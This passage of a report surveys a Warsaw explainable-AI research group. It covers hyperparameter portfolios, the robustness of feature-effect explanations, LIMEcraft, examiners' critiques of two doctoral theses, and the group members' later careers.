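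Good settings did carry over between medical tasks. When Woźnica and colleagues ranked all 1,000 combinations for each task, the average correlation between the rankings of two medical tasks was 0.85, even with the patients divided into two groups, compared with 0.17 between unrelated OpenML datasets. When they gave the tasks different sets of features, from 10 to 100 of the 172, medical tasks still shared more of their ten best settings with each other than with the OpenML tasks.

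The practical gain was much smaller. Models tuned with a portfolio from 22 unrelated OpenML datasets differed in AUC by only about 0.001 from those tuned with the medical portfolio, and the OpenML portfolio got close to the best result after about ten attempts. For one diagnosis, purpura and other bleeding conditions, the OpenML portfolio started out clearly ahead. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting, needed about 30 attempts to catch up with the medical portfolio. So a portfolio saves computing time, but most of that saving doesn't depend on building it from similar tasks.

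Kazienko noted that the experiments used one medical database and one type of model, and asked when the method would make practical sense. *Consolidated learning*, the journal version (Woźnica, Grzyb and colleagues, 2023), suggests some cases where it might, such as hospitals that record patient data to a common protocol and cancer studies that all include the tumour's stage. Moving settings from one hospital to another would be a harder test than MIMIC-IV, where all 12 tasks use the same measurements from the same hospital.

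### How far an explanation can move

SAFE relies on partial dependence curves, so an unreliable curve would give it the wrong ranges. Baniecki's 2022 papers showed that people can deliberately manipulate explanations, including partial dependence and SHAP. He then studied the more general problem of robustness with Giuseppe Casalicchio, Bernd Bischl and Biecek in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024). Feature effects are a family of explanations that includes partial dependence.

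Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average over the rows of the data, which limits how far it can move when some rows change. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the model stays the same, no point can move by more than the share of rows changed, so changing 5% of the rows moves each point by at most 5 percentage points. But one end of the curve can go up while the other goes down, so the difference between them can change by as much as 10 points. A curve that rises by 8 points could therefore become flat or slope the other way, while one that rises by 40 points would still clearly rise. If the model changes instead, for example after retraining, no point can move by more than the largest change in any prediction.

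Explanations can also vary by chance, because programs often average over a random sample to save time instead of using all the data. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 random rows has a typical error of 3 percentage points. Halving this error takes four times as many rows. A small attribution, like the 2 points for being male in the Titanic example, could easily be sampling noise.

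In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024), Baniecki and colleagues choose a small sample that represents the full data well and calculate the explanation from that. They build on kernel thinning, a method by Raaz Dwivedi and Lester Mackey that repeatedly splits a dataset into two halves that are as alike as possible and keeps one. A better sample brings the result closer to the explanation one would get from all the data, but it cannot fix faults in that explanation, such as hidden interactions or averages over unrealistic cases.

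### Studies with users

Accurate explanations are not always useful. In *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) argue that people should look at several explanations in sequence, because the methods complement each other.

For example, partial dependence shows a difference between the models f and g from the first section, which the Shapley values at (1,1) don't show. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the average prediction by 0.5 in f and 0.75 in g.

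Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek also ran a user study and concluded that analysing a model interactively, step by step, "may increase the accuracy and confidence of human decision making". Greater confidence is useful only if accuracy also improves, because a confident user is less likely to notice a bad model.

LIMEcraft, which Hryniewska-Guzik published with Adrianna Grudzień and Biecek in 2022, gives the user a more active role. For images, ordinary LIME makes its artificial cases by hiding different combinations of patches. A program draws these patches, which may cut across an organ or combine it with its surroundings. In LIMEcraft, the user can outline meaningful regions, such as one lung, and alter them to see how the prediction changes. Hryniewska-Guzik and her co-authors report that, in experiments on several models, the tool could help people find parts of an image that point to bias.

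Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik also carried out the research with users, Michał Grochowski (2024) writes in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr inż. Weroniki Hryniewskiej-Guzik*, his review of her doctoral thesis. He praised the interactive approach but asked how sensitive LIMEcraft is to its starting point. LIMEcraft uses k-means, a clustering algorithm whose result can change from run to run, and two users may outline different regions.

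The way users outline regions can greatly affect the explanation. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only if two shadows on a scan are both visible, and 0 otherwise. If a user outlines them as one region, its coefficient is 1. If another user outlines them separately, and LIME gives all four combinations of hidden and visible equal weight, each shadow gets 0.5. These separate coefficients do not show the interaction, just as the Shapley values did not for f. The single coefficient is correct for the pair, but if the outline also included healthy tissue, the user could not tell that the tissue made no difference.

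Grochowski also asked whether having radiologists mark regions improves the model or "only" the explanations. LIME leaves the model unchanged, so marking alone can improve only the explanations. To improve the model, a developer would have to act on what the explanations show, for example by removing misleading images and retraining.

Grochowski's other question was about all the explanation methods in the thesis. Hryniewska-Guzik had compared them on many numerical measures, but he found it hard to say which measures reflected practical usefulness, and he asked whether she had consulted likely users such as radiologists. Consulting them matters especially for LIMEcraft, because its advantage over LIME depends on users knowing which regions of an image belong together, which requires medical training when the image is a chest scan.

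## Doctoral theses and later careers

Kazienko and Grochowski made their comments as examiners of doctoral theses. In Poland, examiners report on a thesis before its public defence. They recommend whether the defence should go ahead and can propose a distinction.

Woźnica and Hryniewska-Guzik each built a thesis mostly from papers written with colleagues. Polish law allows this if the papers share a theme, as Jerzy Stefanowski (2024) explains in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr Katarzyny Woźnicy*, another report on Woźnica's thesis. This format suits a group whose members publish together, but the examiners have to work out who did what.

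Biecek's personal site lists six completed doctorates among the group's current and former senior members:

| Name | Year | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasz Stanisławek | 2021 | *Extraction of information from graphic-rich documents* |
| Barbara Rychalska | 2023 | *A Multimodal and Interpretable Recommender System for Massive Datasets* |
| Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik | 2025 | *A multi-level perspective on the deep learning models…*, about medical images and explanations |
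| Katarzyna Kobylińska | 2025 | *Explainable machine learning for tabular data with examples of medical applications* |
| Krzysztof Kotlarz | 2025 | *The application of deep learning methods in the analysis of livestock genomes* |
| Katarzyna Woźnica | 2025 | *Towards Trustworthy Automated Data Science* |

### Woźnica on automated data science

Woźnica's subject was software that takes over parts of a data scientist's job, such as preparing data, choosing a model and tuning it. She started from the idea that even experienced users will not trust such software if they cannot see what it does. Her five hypotheses, each with its own chapter, were roughly these:

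1. Testing ways of preparing data makes it easier to choose between them.
2. Explanation methods help people check meta-models, which predict how well a learning algorithm will do on a given dataset.
3. A score with a meaning in terms of probability, such as EPP, makes comparisons of models easier to understand, even for non-experts.
4. Good hyperparameters transfer better from related tasks than from generic datasets (consolidated learning).
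5. Ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of a field, can bring expert knowledge into the analysis of data.

Stefanowski considered all five hypotheses confirmed. Kazienko found them rather general and somewhat obvious, citing the fifth as an example. His criticism is fair, because an ontology consists of knowledge about a field, so linking data to one is bound to add such knowledge. The fourth hypothesis could have proved false, and the evidence for it is mixed, since a portfolio from unrelated datasets worked almost as well.

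For the first hypothesis, Woźnica compared ways of filling in missing values. No method was best in every case, which Stefanowski said researchers already knew. Both examiners disputed Woźnica's claim that the study was "the first empirical benchmark of imputation methods". Kazienko suggested searching Google Scholar for earlier studies, and Stefanowski had worked on such experiments with Jerzy Grzymała-Busse at the end of the last century.

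Kazienko's more useful criticism was that Woźnica's 14 datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method works on one and fails on another. He suggested changing the data deliberately, for example by varying how unbalanced a yes-or-no feature is. Filling every gap with the more common answer is right 90% of the time if 90% of the missing answers are "yes", but only half the time if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Such an experiment would show when a method works, which adding more datasets might not.

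Stefanowski thought the second study, on meta-models, probably matched the thesis's title best. A meta-model learns from past experiments to predict how well a model will perform, given its hyperparameters and a description of the dataset. The description can include simple statistics and the scores of basic algorithms such as nearest neighbours. According to Stefanowski, other researchers mostly look for the most accurate meta-model and do not explain how each part of the description contributes. Woźnica studied these contributions by applying ordinary explanation methods to a meta-model trained on OpenML data.

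If two descriptions carry the same information, shuffling one barely reduces the meta-model's performance because it still has the other, so both can look unimportant. Woźnica therefore also used triplots, which show the importance of groups of correlated features, and Kazienko singled these out for praise.

For the fifth hypothesis, she linked features in medical datasets to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. A program can use the links to match columns that have different names but hold related measurements, and so estimate how similar two datasets are. Her similarity measure depends on the direction of comparison. For example, if one dataset has five features and another has the same five among its 50, the larger covers all of the smaller, but the smaller covers only a tenth of the larger. Stefanowski understood that experts had made the links by hand and asked whether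 software could do some of the work.

Kazienko could not tell how Woźnica's share of the work on EPP compared with Gosiewska's. Gosiewska is the EPP article's first author, and according to its statement of contributions, both women studied the score's theoretical properties. He had similar doubts about the papers on consolidated learning and ontologies, although a note that Woźnica wrote the first draft of the consolidated learning paper helped a little. He decided that the research was broad and mature enough whatever her exact share, and he suggested considering a distinction.

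Stefanowski's main criticism was that Woźnica wanted to improve people's trust in automated systems but did no studies with the people who would use them. Many of her experiments measure prediction or tuning instead, and people's trust in a tool may not depend on how well it tunes. Stefanowski acknowledged that trust is very hard to study experimentally, and he asked her to discuss at the defence how far her methods would increase it. He still thought the thesis more than met the legal requirements, and he praised her mathematics, which he said was unusually good for a Polish thesis in this field. Woźnica received her doctorate from the Warsaw University of Technology, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Katarzyna Woznica*.

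### Hryniewska-Guzik on medical images

Hryniewska-Guzik aimed to show that "multifaceted models and human-oriented explanations" improve measures of quality. Three of the six papers in the thesis are about models of lung images, and the other three, including the one on LIMEcraft, are about explanations.

The first paper, from 2021, critically reviews 25 prominent papers on diagnosing COVID-19 and ends with a checklist for people who build models to diagnose it. Grochowski writes that the review reached no positive conclusions about existing methods, but he valued the checklist as a basis for safer medical AI. Two of Hryniewska-Guzik's five co-authors, Przemysław Bombiński and Patryk Szatkowski, are medical doctors, according to *The Team*.

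In a second examiner's report, *Recenzja Rozprawy Doktorskiej mgr Weronika Hryniewicz-Guzik* (the title gets the candidate's surname wrong), Joanna Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024) writes that the review covers the whole process, from choosing data to evaluating results. One step is augmentation, in which developers make extra training images by altering the ones they have. This step requires medical knowledge, because mirroring an image is harmless for most ordinary photographs but puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest scan. Jaworek-Korjakowska thought the conclusions applied to other uses of deep learning.

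In the second paper, Hryniewska-Guzik and her co-authors trained one network to do four tasks on chest CT scans: classify the scan, outline regions, detect abnormalities and reconstruct the image. The tasks share some of the network's parameters, and training reduces a combined error,

total error = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + w₄E₄,

where each E is the error on one task and each w is its weight. The hope is that what the network learns from outlining, for example, will also help it to classify. Jaworek-Korjakowska reports that the multi-task models did better than single-task ones, but she wanted a fuller explanation of the improvement. Grochowski could not tell whether the network learned the tasks together or one after another, and he asked what the practical benefits were.

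The third paper is about "polyrepresentation", the combination of several numerical summaries of the same X-ray. One summary comes from a Siamese network, which learns by comparing pairs of images. Another comes from self-supervised training, which needs no labels, and a third from radiomics, a set of measurements such as texture and shape. According to Jaworek-Korjakowska, the best results mostly came from combining the Siamese and self-supervised summaries with one from a network trained to outline regions. This combination leaves out the radiomic measurements. Grochowski noted that Hryniewska-Guzik had used all 126 of them and asked whether she had considered selecting only the most useful ones.

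The last two papers combine explanations. Different methods can highlight different parts of the same image, and averaging their results may cancel some of the errors. *NormEnsembleXAI* puts the results of several methods on a common scale before combining them. In the other paper, a convolutional network (a standard type of network for images) learns how to combine the results. Grochowski writes that the combined explanations were more accurate and more robust in tests.

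But he also pointed out that some methods give both positive and negative attributions, while others give only positive ones. Suppose one method gives two patches of a scan +0.6 and −0.4, and another, which leaves out the sign, gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.6 and 0. The second patch was evidence against the diagnosis and had a high score from both methods, but its average of 0 makes it seem irrelevant in the combined explanation. Putting the scores on a common scale cannot fix this, because the second method's scores don't include the sign.

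Both examiners thought some of the material was dated. Jaworek-Korjakowska asked why Hryniewska-Guzik had used VGG-13, an older image network, and Grochowski noted that a comparison table stopped at 2020, although better networks had appeared by 2024.

Two of the six papers, on polyrepresentation and *NormEnsembleXAI*, were unpublished preprints when the examiners reviewed the thesis. Grochowski wrote that Hryniewska-Guzik had not submitted them anywhere when he received the thesis, which he called fairly rare for a thesis of this kind. He also complained that the thesis did not state her share of the work, so he had to ask her. Jaworek-Korjakowska's report, written seven weeks later, gives percentages, from 55% for the checklist to 85% for the polyrepresentation paper and the one that uses a network to combine explanations. Hryniewska-Guzik is the first author of all six.

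Both examiners recommended that the defence go ahead. Jaworek-Korjakowska considered the central claim confirmed. Grochowski also asked for a distinction, mainly for the checklist and LIMEcraft, but also for Hryniewska-Guzik's wider research activity, which included four grants and a placement in Taiwan.

### Kobylińska and models that predict equally well

Kobylińska took her doctorate at the University of Warsaw. MIMUW's *Katarzyna Kobylińska* (2025), a notice from the university's mathematics and computer science faculty, dates the defence to 31 March 2025. Biecek supervised the thesis with Mariusz Adamek of the Medical University of Silesia, who specialises in lung cancer prevention and screening.

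Kobylińska and Krzyziński also worked together on the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Developers normally keep and explain only the best-scoring model, but a model with nearly the same score may use the data quite differently.

Suppose two medical tests, each positive or negative, agree for 96 out of 100 patients. One model predicts illness from the first test alone and another from the second alone. The models disagree about four patients, whose diagnoses therefore depend on which model is used. If each model is right about two of the four, their accuracy is identical. A correct explanation of either model attributes its predictions entirely to the test it uses, so a doctor who sees only one explanation could wrongly conclude that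 the other test is useless.

The data here do not show which model is right, so the only remedy is to compare several. The problems with Shapley values and the order of features are different because they arise when people explain a single model, and a better explanation method can reduce them.

### Where they went

Biecek expected two more members, Baniecki and Paulina Tomaszewska, to defend in 2026. Baniecki was still a doctoral student at the University of Warsaw on 7 October, when the science news service Nauka w Polsce (2026) reported in *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* that he had won a prize. It is unclear whether Tomaszewska, whose recent work is on digital pathology, has defended.

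Baniecki and Michał Nauman, who works on reinforcement learning, each won a main Witold Lipski Prize of 25,000 złoty, one of the most prestigious awards in Polish computer science. Baniecki had also completed research placements at Meta in New York and at LMU Munich. In Munich he worked with Maximilian Muschalik, Fabian Fumagalli and Eyke Hüllermeier on explaining vision–language models, according to an interview with the German research centre TRR 318. The FIxLIP paper is on the same subject.

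Baniecki now works at the Centre for Credible AI, part of the Warsaw University of Technology. Biecek is its director, as Marta Baran (2026) notes in *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska*, an announcement of an award he received that November for explaining data and AI to the public. The centre has four teams:

- RED-XAI tests and controls models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.
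- BLUE-XAI studies how people use AI and how far they trust it.
- BIO-XAI works on genomics and molecular modelling.
- PHYS-XAI checks whether models' predictions obey the laws of physics.

The plan for BLUE-XAI includes methods for measuring users' trust, which Stefanowski had found missing from Woźnica's thesis. The Centre for Credible AI's undated *our team* page lists three of the team leaders as "to be announced".

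Of the 19 researchers on the same page, seven also appear on *The Team*: Baniecki, Bartek Sobieski, Vladimir Zaigrajew, Bartosz Kochański, Dawid Płudowski, Agata Kaczmarek and Julian Sienkiewicz. Baniecki is the only person on *The Team* who is also among the eleven in this report's first table. The centre has therefore taken on several of the group's newer members but few of the people who built its early software.

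Sobieski is a "focus lead" at the centre and has been a visiting researcher at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, according to his website, *Bartlomiej "Bart" Sobieski*. In February 2026 the Centre for Credible AI (2026) announced a method he developed with Jakub Grzywaczewski and others for auditing models that predict lung cancer risk. It uses generative AI to change the input and measures how the prediction responds, to test what causes a high predicted risk, since correlation alone could mislead.

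Staniak moved into statistics for proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. He went to the University of Wrocław and has worked on MSstats, a set of R packages for analysing protein measurements.

Less information is available on most of the others. *The Team*, which is undated, lists Krzyziński as a member with a master's degree, and Kozak, Spytek and Wiśniewski as collaborators. Its alumni include Gosiewska, with a master's degree, and Maksymiuk, with a bachelor's. Gosiewska was first author of the EPP article that became a chapter of Woźnica's thesis, but is not on Biecek's list of completed doctorates. This report has no reliable information on where Gosiewska and Maksymiuk work now, or on what Woźnica and Hryniewska-Guzik did after their doctorates.

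Kozak organises the group's educational projects. She and Biecek wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*, which teaches the subject partly through comics. According to Baran, Biecek had the idea of using comics while working on the PISA study of school pupils at the OECD in Paris, and his series *Beta i Bit* now has more than ten books.
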